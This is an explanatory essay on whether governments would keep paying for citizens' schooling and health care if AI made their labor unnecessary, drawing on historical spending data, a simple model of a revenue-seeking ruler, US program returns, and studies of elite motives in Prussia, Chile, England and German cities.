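# Would states still pay for citizens' health and education if they no longer needed their labor?

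## What states provide, and why the need for labor might matter

State provision is the schooling, public health, medical care and income support that a government pays for or runs. Almost every government now supplies some of each, and together they take up more than half of the world's public spending. In the nineteenth century, governments everywhere spent less than a tenth of what their economies produced, mostly on soldiers, courts, police, officials and roads.

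Economists and historians have offered many explanations for the change, and several of them are based on citizens' usefulness to the state. A state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep people healthy and teach them to read. Such spending builds human capital, meaning the health, knowledge and skills that make a person's work more productive. If citizens were no longer useful in these ways, the state would lose that reason to invest in them, which is why some people expect governments to stop doing so once artificial intelligence can do the citizens' work. Whether governments would stop depends on how much of their spending on health and education was due to that reason.

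### How recent mass provision is

In *Human Capital, Unequal Opportunities and Productivity Convergence*, Bharti, Gethin and colleagues (2025) assembled the longest record of public spending, with budgets for the whole world from 1800 onward. They express each item as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year.

| Share of world GDP | Then | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
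| All public spending | 3% in 1800; under 10% in every region until the First World War | 31% |
| Education | under 1% before 1900 | 4–4.5% |
| Health | under 0.5% before 1900 | about 5% |
| Pensions, unemployment pay, family benefits and similar | almost nothing in the early 1900s | about 8% |
| Armed forces | mostly 1–2%, outside major wars | about 2% |

Military budgets barely changed as a share of output over two centuries, so nearly all the growth of government came from spending on people. The early figures are less reliable than the later ones. Records are fairly complete from 1800 for most large Western countries, but they begin only around 1880 to 1900 for large countries elsewhere, and Bharti and colleagues filled the earlier gaps with estimates from similar places. Governments outside the West spent very little at the time, so errors in those estimates can have little effect on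 the trend.

Government spending varies widely around the world average. European governments spent about 44 percent of GDP in 2025, and those of sub-Saharan Africa spent 17 percent. The two regions spend similar shares of GDP on education, but sub-Saharan African countries are much poorer and have far more children to teach. Adjusted for price differences, public education spending per person under 25 in 2025 was €220 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with €9,025 in North America and Oceania.

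Enrollment also rose late and steeply. Kling, in *Obedience School*, a review of the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* (2024), quotes her estimate that one in ten of the world's children attended primary school in the 1850s. A majority of Europe's children were in school by about 1850, but in England, decades into its industrialization, the share was still under 9 percent. Worldwide, enrollment reached 31 percent of boys and 23 percent of girls by 1900, and 91 and 89 percent in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *A century of progress in access to primary education*. Where UNESCO has no records for the years before 1985, Our World in Data uses historical estimates corrected for pupils who repeat a grade (*Net enrollment rate in primary education*, 2026).

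Progress has since slowed. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), about 10 percent of primary-age children were out of school in 2024. The out-of-school rate for primary and secondary ages combined has hardly changed since 2015, though completion rates have kept rising, and 88 percent of children now finish primary school.

School attendance does not guarantee learning. Only 58 percent of pupils worldwide reached a minimum standard of reading at the end of primary school in 2019, the latest year for which the UN Statistics Division gives a global estimate. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) found that pupils' mathematics scores were only weakly correlated with a country's average years of schooling (0.07) and with its education spending (0.26). A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship,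 and 0 would mean none. A government can therefore fill classrooms without adding much human capital, so a high enrollment rate is poor evidence that it was trying to build human capital.

### Four kinds of provision

States that no longer needed their citizens' labor could keep some kinds of provision and cut others. Four kinds should be considered separately because they benefit different people and depend on work to different degrees.

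Basic schooling takes the longest to benefit a government that wants skilled labor, because a six-year-old is ten years or more from a full working life. It is also the only one of the four that carries a message, because whoever sets the curriculum decides what a generation of children is taught about the state.

Infection control covers clean water, sewers and vaccines. It benefits even people who did not pay for it, because a person who does not catch cholera does not pass it on. Spending on it is hard to find in the figures because it is split across categories. International accounting rules place water supply under housing and sewage under environmental protection, and Bharti and colleagues put both in a residual group that also holds research and culture, while vaccination counts as health. The 5 percent of GDP that governments spend on health therefore goes mostly to treating patients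 and excludes some of the public works that did most to stop epidemics.

Personal medical care is treatment for a particular patient, who gets most of the benefit. Governments were late to fund it. Records are scant, but Our World in Data's *The expansion of healthcare* puts public spending on health care below 1 percent of national income everywhere until 1930. Early public insurance covered workers, and by 1935 it reached half the labor force in eleven European countries, according to Our World in Data's *Financing healthcare*. Today, people aged 65 and over receive about three times as much health spending per head as younger people, by the estimate that Bharti and colleagues use. Much of modern medical care therefore goes to people whose working lives are over. This is hard to explain by a need for their labor, though retired people once paid taxes and still vote.

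Income support is money paid to people who are old, unemployed, sick or raising children. It is the largest of the four in government budgets worldwide, and the least closely tied to production. Bharti and colleagues compared countries over two centuries and found that those that spent more on education and health tended to have faster growth in output per hour worked. They found no robust relation of that kind for income support. If states paid only for what made workers more productive, it would be hard to explain why income support is the largest of the four.

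### Six reasons, and what happens to them without work

Elites, meaning the people who control government policy or own most of the wealth, decide what states provide. They have had at least six possible reasons to spend money on the general population.

The plainest reason for states to pay for health and education is tax revenue, since healthy and educated workers earn more and the state takes a share. Employers also profit from a supply of literate, capable workers that no single firm would pay to train. Mass armies, which draw hundreds of thousands or millions of people from the whole population, need recruits who are fit and can follow written orders. States use schools for political training, to make children obedient to the state or loyal to the nation. Because disease can spread to them, the rich have a stake in the health of the poor. Finally, a government gains political support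 when it provides for people who could otherwise vote it out, rebel or withdraw their loyalty.

States no longer need labor when more or better human work would add almost nothing to output, state revenue or military strength. Under that condition, the reasons for funding health and education that depend on taxes, profits and armies disappear almost by definition. The other reasons would not disappear directly, because people whose work has no economic value can still spread disease, vote or revolt, and a government that fears them may still want their children in school. But some of these reasons could weaken indirectly, because a population that can no longer threaten to stop work or refuse military service has less bargaining power.

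The question is how much states would still provide, and of what kind, if the reasons that depend on people's usefulness disappeared. A state that wanted only obedience from its schools might keep all of them open but teach very little mathematics. One that feared only epidemics might maintain the waterworks but let the hospitals decay.

No state has entirely stopped needing its citizens' labor. The nearest cases are rentier states, which are funded mainly by resource rents or other outside income rather than by taxing their people's work. Resource rents are income from oil, gas or minerals above the cost of extracting them. Rentier states still need some labor, at least to run ministries and staff clinics. But their revenue depends much less than other states' does on how productive the average citizen is, so their record on schools and health is the closest thing to a test.

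### Telling a motive from an effect

The effects of education and health provision do not by themselves show why governments supplied it. Bharti and colleagues found that when a country's public and private spending on education and health was higher by 1 percent of GDP, its output per hour grew about 0.1 percentage points a year faster, which they read as a return of roughly 10 percent. They do not present the estimate as proof that the spending caused the growth, and even such proof would not show whether any minister had growth in mind.

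A state's reasons for educating its citizens can differ greatly from the economic effects, as they did in Prussia. Frederick II made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, when the kingdom was still agrarian. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, quotes his instruction to his education minister that country teachers should "educate them far enough that they neither steal nor murder". The king worried that peasants who learned more than this would leave for the towns to become clerks. If schooling later made Prussia richer by helping their descendants become clerks, it did so through a change he had hoped to prevent.

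Governments often fail at what they attempt, so the results of schooling don't show why they provided it. Paglayan argues that elites expanded schools to make the masses obedient, but adds that the schools may not have succeeded. Likewise, low test scores don't show that a government never wanted skilled workers.

Better evidence of a government's motives comes from when it acted, where it built first, who voted for the measure, and what its leaders said in private.

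The timing of Chile's school reform suggests that legislators acted out of fear of another revolt. Bills to organize primary schooling nationally failed in 1843 and 1849, although arguments for mass education were already circulating among the country's leading politicians. Congress passed such a law in 1860, the year after a civil war in which a popular rebellion nearly defeated the government. The timing alone cannot prove the motive, because wars also change other things, such as the state's capacity to raise money. Paglayan checked revenue and found that it fell nationally between 1859 and 1864, while the new schools were being built.

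The location of Chile's new schools helps separate explanations that timing alone cannot. The government concentrated them in Atacama, the mining province where the revolt began. Neighboring Coquimbo, which had joined the rebellion but given up quickly, saw no comparable expansion. It also mined copper and silver, so a wish to develop mining would not explain the difference. The schools were also unlikely to be a concession to the rebels, because they taught Catholic doctrine and the rebels wanted the Church out of public affairs.

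In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) studied how Members of Parliament voted on the Balfour Act of 1902, which consolidated England's national school system and created publicly supported secondary schools. Members were more likely to support it if industry in their counties relied more heavily on skilled workers. They take this as evidence that factory owners wanted an educated workforce, and against the rival view that elites granted such reforms to prevent a revolution. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because parents in counties with many skilled jobs also had reason to want secondary schools, and some of them could vote.

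Private statements deserve more weight than speeches, which are meant to persuade. Frederick was giving orders to a subordinate and had no audience to win over. Manuel Montt, Chile's president during the civil war, told Congress in 1859 that disorder was rooted in popular ignorance and that a system of common schools was its most urgent task. He may have believed this, or he may have thought it would get frightened legislators to pay for schools. It helps to compare his addresses of 1857 and 1858, before the war, in which he mentioned primary schools only briefly and said he was satisfied with their growth.

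A government's reasons for providing schools can change, so even good evidence about why it first built them may not explain why it still runs them. According to Galor and Moav, the school reforms that began in England in the 1830s owed more to religion, social control and military efficiency than to industry, but manufacturers took up the cause later, as their need for skilled workers grew. A school system founded to produce obedient subjects may survive today because it produces taxpayers, or because parents would vote out anyone who closed it. The founding motives show which reasons were once strong enough to make governments act. Evidence about which reasons could sustain provision on their own has to come from places and groups where the need for labor is already weak.

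## How a treasury earns back spending on schooling and health

The fiscal return on schooling or health care is the later tax revenue it brings in, plus any savings on benefits and medical care, compared with its cost. This return gives even a ruler who doesn't care about his subjects' welfare a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but most of it depends on their working.

### What a selfish ruler would pay for

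McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, showed why a ruler who wanted only income would still provide public goods. They begin with the leader of a bandit gang. Where bandits roam freely, people have little reason to produce anything, so there is little to steal. A leader who can hold one territory does better by taxing it year after year. McGuire and Olson call his stake "encompassing" because he gains a share of any increase in what his subjects produce. He therefore earns more if he limits his taxes, since very high ones shrink the economy, and spends part of the revenue on things that make his subjects more productive.

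Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the model in a few equations. The ruler takes a fixed share of output in tax, pays for public goods and keeps the rest. He raises spending until one more dollar spent brings in one more dollar of tax. They have in mind public goods such as courts, defense, a stable currency and infrastructure, but the same reasoning covers schools and clinics to the extent that these make people more productive.

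Schools and clinics also bring rulers benefits other than revenue. Once the model includes those benefits, the ruler raises spending until

*t* · *Y*′(*G*) + *V*′(*G*) = *c*

- *G* is the amount of provision, for instance the number of pupils in school for a year, and *c* is the cost of one more unit of it.
- *Y* is the country's output, and *Y*′(*G*) is the amount by which output rises when the ruler provides one more unit.
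- *t* is the share of output that the ruler takes in tax.
- *V* is everything he gains from provision apart from revenue, such as political support, obedience, fit soldiers or protection from disease. *V*′(*G*) is how much of this one more unit adds.

A ruler expands schooling or health care until the gain from one more unit no longer covers its cost. That gain usually falls as provision grows, because a district's first clinic does more good than its fifth. Since the benefits of schooling arrive years after the spending, the gains have to be discounted to their present value.

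A ruler who cared only about revenue would spend less than his subjects would want. If he takes 30 percent of output, a dollar of spending must raise output by $3.33 before he gets his dollar back, but the country becomes richer whenever output rises by more than $1. A local government might not make up the difference. Azfar and McGuire show that a local democracy under such a ruler would levy no tax and provide nothing, because the ruler's taxes are already so high that a further tax would cost residents more than the extra services were worth.

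When labor is unneeded, healthier or better-taught people by definition add almost nothing to output, so *Y*′(*G*) is close to zero. The revenue term then drops out, no matter how rich the country is or how much of its output the ruler takes. This leaves *V*′(*G*) = *c*, so the ruler pays only for schooling and health care that are worth their cost to him for reasons other than tax and military strength.

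This would also be true of a democracy. Azfar and McGuire find that a democracy ordinarily provides more public goods than an autocrat, but they assume that public goods are valuable only for what they add to output. On that assumption, even a perfectly benevolent government would provide none once *Y*′ fell to zero. Real voters want to be healthy whether or not it makes them productive, and a government that answers to them gains support by helping them stay healthy. In the model, that gain belongs in *V*.

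Oil income doesn't depend on how educated citizens are, so it enlarges the ruler's budget without raising *Y*′, the output added by another year of schooling. He may still spend more. A poor government that cannot borrow may have to forgo schools that would have repaid their cost, and oil money lets it build them. A rich ruler may also be more willing to spend money to be popular. But if he uses the oil money to abolish taxes on work, *t* falls to zero and the revenue term disappears, even though workers are still productive. That state then has the same spending condition as one that doesn't need labor, although its employers would still want capable workers.

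### A worked example

Suppose a state spends 10,000 a year on a child's schooling for twelve years, and the schooling raises the child's later earnings by 24,000 a year for forty years. If the state takes 30 percent of earnings in tax, it collects an extra 7,200 a year. In total, it spends 120,000 and collects 288,000 in extra tax.

Most of that revenue arrives decades after the spending, and the state could have earned interest on the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a payment due in *n* years is worth its face value divided by 1.03 multiplied by itself *n* times. Counting from the child's sixth birthday, with each payment at the end of its year:

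cost = 10,000 × (1 − 1/1.03¹²) / 0.03 ≈ 99,500

revenue = 7,200 × (1 − 1/1.03⁴⁰) / 0.03 × 1/1.03¹² ≈ 116,700

The treasury gains about 17,200, getting back 1.17 for every 1 it spent. This thin surplus would vanish if the schooling raised earnings by 20,500 a year instead of 24,000, if the tax rate were below 26 percent, or if the discount rate were above about 3.7 percent. If schooling added nothing to earnings, the treasury would lose the whole 99,500.

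The country gains far more than the treasury does. If earnings reflect what people produce, the schooling adds about 389,000 to output in present value, nearly four times its cost. If it had raised earnings by only 15,000 a year, output would still have risen by 243,000, but the treasury would have collected just 73,000. A ruler who wanted only revenue would not have paid for the schooling in that case.

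### Rulers who would not wait, or would not dare

In the example, the treasury does not break even until the former pupil is 48, so a ruler who expects to be gone by then has little reason to care about the return. Olson (1993) pointed out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that an autocrat with a short expected tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield during that tenure. Although he cannot confiscate an education, he can decline to pay for one. McGuire and Olson's argument therefore applies to rulers who expect to stay in power long enough to collect the return, or who care what their successors will collect.

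Elected governments also tend to look only a few years ahead. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost the US government. *Exploring the Effects of Medicaid During Childhood on the Economy*, by CBO analysts Ash, Carrington and colleagues (2023), explains that the office's conventional estimates cover about ten years and assume that a bill leaves the size of the economy unchanged. If Congress extends health insurance to more children, the estimate includes the premiums or medical bills but not the taxes that the children will pay as adults.

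The extra tax revenue may also go to a different government from the one that paid for the schooling or health care. Harvard Magazine gives the example of someone raised in poverty in Ohio who later takes a better job in New York, so Ohio collects no tax on her higher income. Even people who stay in their home state pay most of their taxes to the federal government, the economist Nathaniel Hendren told the magazine, while states and cities decide much of the spending on schools.

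Other rulers, such as Frederick II of Prussia, have feared the effects of too much schooling. In the model, this fear makes *V*′ negative, so the ruler spends less on schools than he would if he considered only revenue. If he no longer needed labor, he would lose the revenue that justified schooling and would have no reason to fund it, except for any lessons he thought made people more loyal. Vaccination and clean water do not raise the same worry, so he might cut schooling well before he cut those.

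### What American programs have returned

The best evidence on actual returns comes from the United States, where researchers can link childhood programs to adult earnings. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) compiled results for 133 policy changes over half a century. They calculated each policy's net cost to the government by taking its initial cost, subtracting later tax revenue and savings, and adding any tax lost because people worked less. They discounted at 3 percent, as in the example above.

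The table restates each policy's net cost as money returned per dollar spent. A policy that returned more than $1 repaid its cost. One with a negative return cost the government more than it first spent. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for sampling error.

| Policy | Returned per $1 spent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| School spending under funding equalization | $2.03 | $1.06 to $3.02 |
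| Health insurance for children | $1.78 | $0.83 to $3.52 |
| College for young people | $1.36 | $0.27 to $2.76 |
| Head Start (preschool) | $1.11 | $0.73 to $1.52 |
| Perry Preschool | $0.92 | $0.32 to $1.52 |
| Abecedarian (preschool) | $0.78 | −$0.15 to $1.76 |
| Job training | $0.17 | −$0.75 to $1.09 |
| Cash transfers | −$0.16 | −$0.34 to $0.11 |
| Disability insurance | −$0.18 | −$0.22 to −$0.14 |
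| Health insurance for adults | −$0.67 | −$1.39 to −$0.01 |
| Unemployment insurance | −$0.95 | −$1.26 to −$0.63 |

Some of the strongest evidence that a treasury can earn back this spending comes from children's health insurance. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser examined four expansions of Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes, and found that three repaid their full cost. The fourth, the program's introduction in the 1960s, had repaid 83 cents on the dollar by the time the children were 55 and may have repaid the rest since.

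The figure for schools is higher but less certain, because it comes from a single study of reforms that evened out funding between schools. An estimate for extra school spending in Michigan, which Hendren and Sprung-Keyser left out of their main sample, implies a return of only about 5 cents. The three preschool programs in the table averaged 94 cents, just short of repaying their cost. All these figures measure the return on additional spending in a country where nearly every child already went to school, not the return on basic schooling as a whole. The first years of schooling in a country without any could return much more or much less.

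Programs tended to repay their cost when they raised people's earnings. Florida International University admitted some students who had barely met its academic cutoff, and their earnings rose enough to leave the government about $24,400 better off per student. Massachusetts gave scholarships to students who would mostly have gone to college anyway. Some switched to colleges with lower graduation rates, and each dollar of scholarship cost the government $1.68. Job Corps, a federal training program for disadvantaged youth, cost about $16,200 per participant and brought in $52 in extra tax over twenty years.

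These estimates could be too favorable to children's programs. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculated that studies of children that found a clear benefit were 3.7 times as likely to be published as those that found no significant effect. When they corrected for this, programs for children still did better than those for adults. The same was true at discount rates of 7 or 10 percent, though the returns were lower.

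The discount rate matters more to whether a program breaks even. Ash and colleagues estimated that a year of Medicaid in childhood raises adult earnings by about 0.5 percent. If the government funds that year by cutting other spending, they estimated that the $1,700 it spends returns about $3,400 in present value when discounted at the government's borrowing cost, but only about $800 when the discount rate also accounts for market risk. The difference is large because the full return takes more than 70 years to arrive. If the government borrows to pay for the coverage, interest reduces the return.

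Kowalski (2026), in *Developing Insights to Improve Targeting of Health Interventions*, summarizes a study of Americans born between 1981 and 1984, whose access to Medicaid as children varied with their state and month of birth. By the time they were 28, the federal government had recovered 58 cents of each dollar spent on their childhood Medicaid through higher taxes and lower tax credits. Kowalski and colleagues have now followed them to age 38, and she reports that the returns have continued.

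### How much of the return depends on work

Most of this money reaches the government because people earn more. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser give a full breakdown for one of the most successful policies, the extension of Medicaid to more pregnant women and infants between 1979 and 1992.

| Effect on government budgets, per woman insured | Present value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the insurance | −$3,473 |
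| Tax lost because mothers worked less | −$564 |
| Subsidies for children who later went to college | −$371 |
| Savings on the children's later health care | about +$1,400 |
| Tax on the children's higher earnings | +$10,024 |
| Net gain | +$7,014 |

Taxes on the children's earnings, together with a small saving on food stamps as their incomes rose, made up 88 percent of the money the government recovered. More than half of that tax revenue is a forecast for the years after age 36. Health care savings alone would have repaid only about 40 cents of each dollar spent on insurance. Ash and colleagues derive their entire return from higher earnings and the extra capital income from a more productive workforce.

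Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculate that a Medicaid expansion for children born after September 30, 1983 returned about $1.20 per dollar through lower spending on their medical care as adults, without any contribution from earnings. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows that a fiscal return does not have to come from work. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labor would still save money by preventing childhood illness, but only if it intended to go on paying for adults' medical care.

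Revenue also seems not to have been the main influence on this spending in the United States. A government that wanted to maximize revenue would have kept expanding programs for poor children until the last dollar returned only a dollar, but Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found no sign of falling returns over the decades. They suggest several possible reasons, including politicians' short horizons, the split between local spending and federal taxes, and poor children's lack of political power. Governments also spent heavily on adults and lost money on it, so that spending must already rest on reasons that belong in *V*.

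Unemployment insurance and cash transfers cost the treasury more than the sums it pays out, partly because some recipients work less and pay less tax. If the state no longer gained anything from their work, that part of the cost of income support would disappear.

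## Employers and landowners: who paid for schools, clean water and clinics

Employers can profit from healthy, educated workers even when the treasury does not. In the nineteenth century, wealthy property owners dominated many of the parliaments and town councils that decided on schools and waterworks, so their profits influenced what governments built. Their support counts toward *V*, the gains other than revenue, in the ruler's spending condition. Factory owners often wanted this spending, but large landowners often opposed it even though they also needed many workers.

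### How skilled workers raise the return on machines

Factory owners had an interest in schools because machinery earns more when skilled labor is plentiful, a relationship economists call complementarity. A workshop with ten lathes but only two workers who can run them earns nothing from the other eight machines. If the town's school trains eight more operators, the owner can profit from all ten lathes without buying another machine.

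Galor and Moav describe an economy in which output *Y* depends on machines and human capital:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *H*^(1 − α)

- *K* is the stock of machines and other physical capital, *H* is the workers' total human capital, and *A* is the level of technology.
- α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of machines. The rest goes to workers as wages.

Each unit of machinery then earns

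*r* = α × *A* × (*H*/*K*)^(1 − α)

If α is one third and industrialists double their machines while human capital stays the same, the return on each machine falls by 37 percent. If human capital doubles too, the return recovers completely. The more machinery industrialists owned, the more they stood to gain from better-educated workers.

Employers stood to profit if the state educated everyone and not just a few apprentices. A second year of school adds less to a person's skill than the first, so the same money produces more skill in total when it is spread across more children. Poor parents could not borrow to pay for schooling, and a firm that paid for it might lose the pupil to a competitor. James Kitson, an ironmaster in Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would do so "in order that others may reap the benefit".

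Industrialists did not always gain from schools, however. Galor and Moav assume that the first money spent on a child's schooling adds a limited amount, γ, to the child's human capital. Shifting money from machines to schools then pays only when

*K*/*H* > α / ((1 − α) × γ)

Below that threshold, money earns more invested in machinery than in schooling, so nobody in the model wants a school tax, not even the workers. If labor were unneeded, the threshold could rise for two reasons. If schooling no longer made people more productive, γ would fall to zero. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, α would approach 1. Either change would raise the threshold without limit, so industrialists would never support schools, however much machinery they owned.

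In this model, the formula fixes each side's share of output, so workers and capitalists both want the school tax that makes output as large as possible. Galor and Moav note that if machines could replace skilled workers more easily than the formula assumes, the poor would want a higher school tax than the rich.

### The vote of 1902

Galor and Moav found that members of Parliament from counties with more skilled employment were more likely to support the Balfour Act of 1902. Of 562 members, 221 voted for the act, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. The finding is based on the 455 members whom Galor and Moav could identify as Liberals or Conservatives. Earlier English education acts can't be tested this way because Parliament passed them by voice vote, which left no record of how each member voted.

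Party and religion also mattered a great deal. Conservatives voted 155 to 3 for the act and Liberals 98 to 19 against it. The act gave the Church of England a role in the schools, which Protestants outside that church resented. Once Galor and Moav accounted for party, religion, income and region, the estimated effect of skilled employment fell by more than half and was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. They argue that the smaller figure leaves out part of the effect, because counties with more skilled jobs also elected more Conservatives. They found no such pattern in a vote on an income tax bill the same year, so members from counties with more skilled jobs did not simply vote alike on everything.

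The measure of skill is the weakest part of the test. It is the share of a county's people who worked in a group of occupations that included mechanical and electrical engineering, but also shops, banks, insurance and the professions. Galor and Moav took it from a historical dataset that labels the group "Middle Class". A county could score highly because it had many clerks and shopkeepers rather than because its manufacturers were short of skilled workers.

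### England's late schools and Prussia's early ones

The order of events in England and Prussia seems to contradict the theory. England industrialized first but had no national system of public schools until 1870, while Prussia ordered its villagers to school when it was still agrarian. Around 1850, 30 to 33 percent of English adults could not read or write, compared with 20 percent in Prussia (Goñi 2016, *Landed Elites and Education Provision in England and Wales*).

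Galor and Moav reply that early machines did not need educated workers. In 1841, only 4.9 percent of working men and 2.2 percent of working women in England had jobs that strictly required literacy. Children were useful in the mills, and employers would have lost their labor by sending them to school. Demand for skills grew later, and from the 1850s employers increasingly asked for literacy in job advertisements. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures, and Lyon Playfair, one of the jurors, blamed the lack of industrial education. In 1870 Parliament made the state responsible for elementary schooling. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900.

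Wage data do not clearly support this account. If English employers had been running short of skilled workers, skilled pay should have risen relative to unskilled pay, but the gap stayed fairly stable. Galor and Moav suggest the schools increased the supply of skills about as fast as industry increased the demand. That is possible, but in that case wages would not be evidence that demand grew.

They accept that Prussia first built schools for political and military reasons and that industry shaped them afterward. Secondary enrollment there rose sixfold between 1870 and 1911, and more schools taught mathematics and science. Employers' need for skills therefore explains the growth of secondary and technical education better than it explains the first village schools. Primary schooling began in several countries before employers had much use for it, so it might continue even if they no longer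 needed it.

### Landowners and school spending

Schooling could cost landowners money even when it made their country richer. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2009) observe in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions* that education raised productivity more in factories than in fields. Educated farm workers could earn more in town, so some left, and landowners had to pay the rest more to keep them. A small farmer might make up the loss when his own children took town jobs, but the owner of a large estate could not unless he had also invested heavily in industry.

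Galor and colleagues tested this on 41 American states between 1880 and 1940, when high schools spread across the country. In 1900, Alabama spent $3.16 per child on schools and Massachusetts spent $44.57, in 1920 dollars. For each state, the researchers counted how many of the largest farms it took to make up a fifth of the farmland in 1880, then calculated what share of the land the same number of farms held in 1900 and 1920. In the South, that share fell from 20 percent to 8 percent.

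Where large farms' share of the land fell further, school spending later grew faster. A drop of ten percentage points went with a rise of 21 to 27 percent in spending per child. Galor and colleagues compared changes within states, so fixed differences between states such as Alabama and Massachusetts can't explain the result. They also used the price of cotton, a crop that favored large plantations. That price fell by half relative to corn between 1880 and 1940, and large farms' share fell more in states with a climate suited to cotton. When they used only the changes in landholding predicted by climate and cotton prices, the estimated effect was larger.

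Racial exclusion could still account for part of the result. Southern states, where plantations were most common, spent little on Black children and kept many out of school. Galor and colleagues controlled for the Black share of each state's population, but that is a rough measure of how severely a state discriminated. A fall in the cotton price could also have affected Southern school budgets regardless of who owned the land.

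An 1870 act let England's local school boards tax property to pay for schools, at a time when fewer than 5,000 people owned more than half the land. Goñi (2022), in *Landed elites and education provision in England*, found that boards raised less money and built fewer schools in counties where large estates held more of the land, and that pupils there were less likely to pass the national examinations. The pattern was strong where the land belonged to peers, who controlled most public offices, and disappeared where it belonged to commoners. Landowners had reason to resist because the school tax fell mainly on them. They also seem to have feared losing workers, since the effect was stronger where rural laborers could easily move away.

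*Landownership Concentration and the Expansion of Education* (Cinnirella and Hornung, 2011) finds that in nineteenth-century Prussia, too, fewer children went to school where large landowners held more of the land. Sweden was an exception. In *Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth-century Sweden*, Andersson and Berger (2019) compared more than 2,000 local governments and found that those controlled by landed elites spent more on schools than those controlled by capitalists. They link this to the landlords' traditional role as local patrons and to the growing number of landless rural people.

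Large landowners in South Korea lost their estates in a 1950 land reform that nearly abolished tenant farming. Education rose from 8 percent of government spending in 1948 to 14.9 percent in 1960. Galor and colleagues suggest that the reform may have removed the landowners' reason to oppose schools, or that landowners may have lost the power to stop either the reform or the spending on schools.

American planters and English peers depended heavily on labor, but many of them resisted schools because they wanted their workers to stay cheap and nearby. The same was true in Mexico. After the revolution of 1910 promised free, compulsory schooling, enrollment rose quickly in the north but hardly at all in the southern states, where large estates worked their laborers almost as slaves. Elites who needed workers therefore did not necessarily educate them. Employers had reason to support schooling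 where an educated worker was worth more to them than one who could not leave.

### Cholera and waterworks in German cities

Clean water keeps workers alive, whatever their skills. *The Mortality Impact of Cholera in Germany* (Kappner 2025) counts nearly half a million cholera deaths in the country in the nineteenth century. *Private Interest in the Public Good* (Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner 2026) studies whether the 1866 epidemic led local elites to build modern waterworks because they feared losing more of their workers.

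Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner studied more than 2,500 cities. According to a summary of the study on the research blog 190researchblog, a city that escaped the 1866 cholera epidemic had a 1.1 percent chance of opening waterworks in a given year. In cities that cholera had struck, the chance was 0.4 percentage points higher, an increase of about 35 percent. Over 45 years, a yearly chance of 1.1 percent would give waterworks to about 39 percent of cities, and a chance of 1.5 percent to about 49 percent. That gap of about 10 percentage points is close to the one the researchers found for 1911, when the cities struck in 1866 were 11 percentage points more likely to have waterworks.

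A simple comparison could mislead, because crowded, fast-growing cities were more likely both to catch cholera and to need piped water. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner therefore used the Austro-Prussian War of the same year. Soldiers carried the disease, and the researchers used an epidemiological model to estimate how many deaths in each city were due to troop movements. Generals chose their routes for military reasons, so these deaths should have had little to do with a city's plans for its water supply. Cities with more of these deaths were also more likely to build waterworks. The method would fail if troops tended to pass through cities that would have built waterworks anyway, for instance because armies traveled by rail and railway towns grew faster.

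About two thirds of those who died in cholera epidemics were of working age, and industrialists could lose skilled workers they needed to run expensive machines. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner found that cities with strong commercial and industrial elites were more likely to respond by building waterworks. Few cities run by agricultural elites built them, even after severe outbreaks. Fear of infection also gave the rich a reason to build waterworks, but it should have moved agricultural elites too, unless they felt safe on their estates.

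Poor voters probably did not force these decisions, because many German cities gave votes in proportion to taxes paid. *Water, Politics, and Disease* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) reports that the head of the Krupp steel family alone chose a third of Essen's city council between 1886 and 1894.

Industrialists also wanted water for other reasons. Steelmaking and textile finishing use a lot of it, and rich households liked having it on tap. Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner report that their results hold when they account for industries that needed water in production. This makes it harder to explain the whole pattern by factories' need for water, but it does not rule out household convenience.

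Earlier research had made the link with cholera look doubtful. Gallardo-Albarrán had compared deaths in 1866 with the opening dates of waterworks in 77 Prussian cities and found no clear relationship. Some of the worst-hit cities built within a few years, while others waited until the 1890s. In *"Cholera Forcing" and the Urban Water Infrastructure*, Kappner also disputed the popular account that Berlin's water and sewers were an efficient response to cholera. Berlin's council was so unwilling to pay for waterworks that an agency of the Prussian state arranged for a private company to build them, and they opened in 1856. The newer study deserves more weight on the general question because it covers over thirty times as many cities and has a way to isolate the effect of the epidemic. But it found a 35 percent increase in a small chance, which is consistent with there being many cities like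 Berlin.

### Prevention and medical care in Prussia

Prussian elites seem to have had different reasons for preventing disease than for treating it. In *Elite Structure and the Provision of Health-Promoting Public Goods*, Krieger (2020) classified more than 5,000 Prussian politicians by whether they or their close relatives owned agricultural land. He then counted how many municipalities in each of 378 counties and county-level cities had each of eight kinds of health service in 1911. Five mainly prevented disease: water supply, sewers, waste collection, public baths and slaughterhouses. The other three, hospitals, nursing facilities and public health funds, gave people access to care.

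Counties where politicians without land held more power had more of both kinds, but how much more is uncertain. In a direct comparison, counties where these politicians had one standard deviation more power (a typical difference between counties) had 0.08 standard deviations more provision. When Krieger used soil type to isolate differences in landowners' power, the estimate was 0.34.

Krieger doubts that the theory about landowners and schools can explain this result, because farm work takes strength and a landowner should care about his workers' health even if he doesn't need them to read. The difference was in the workplace, since elites without land provided more disease prevention where people worked close together and one sick worker could infect many others. Crowding did not have this effect on hospitals and the other forms of care.

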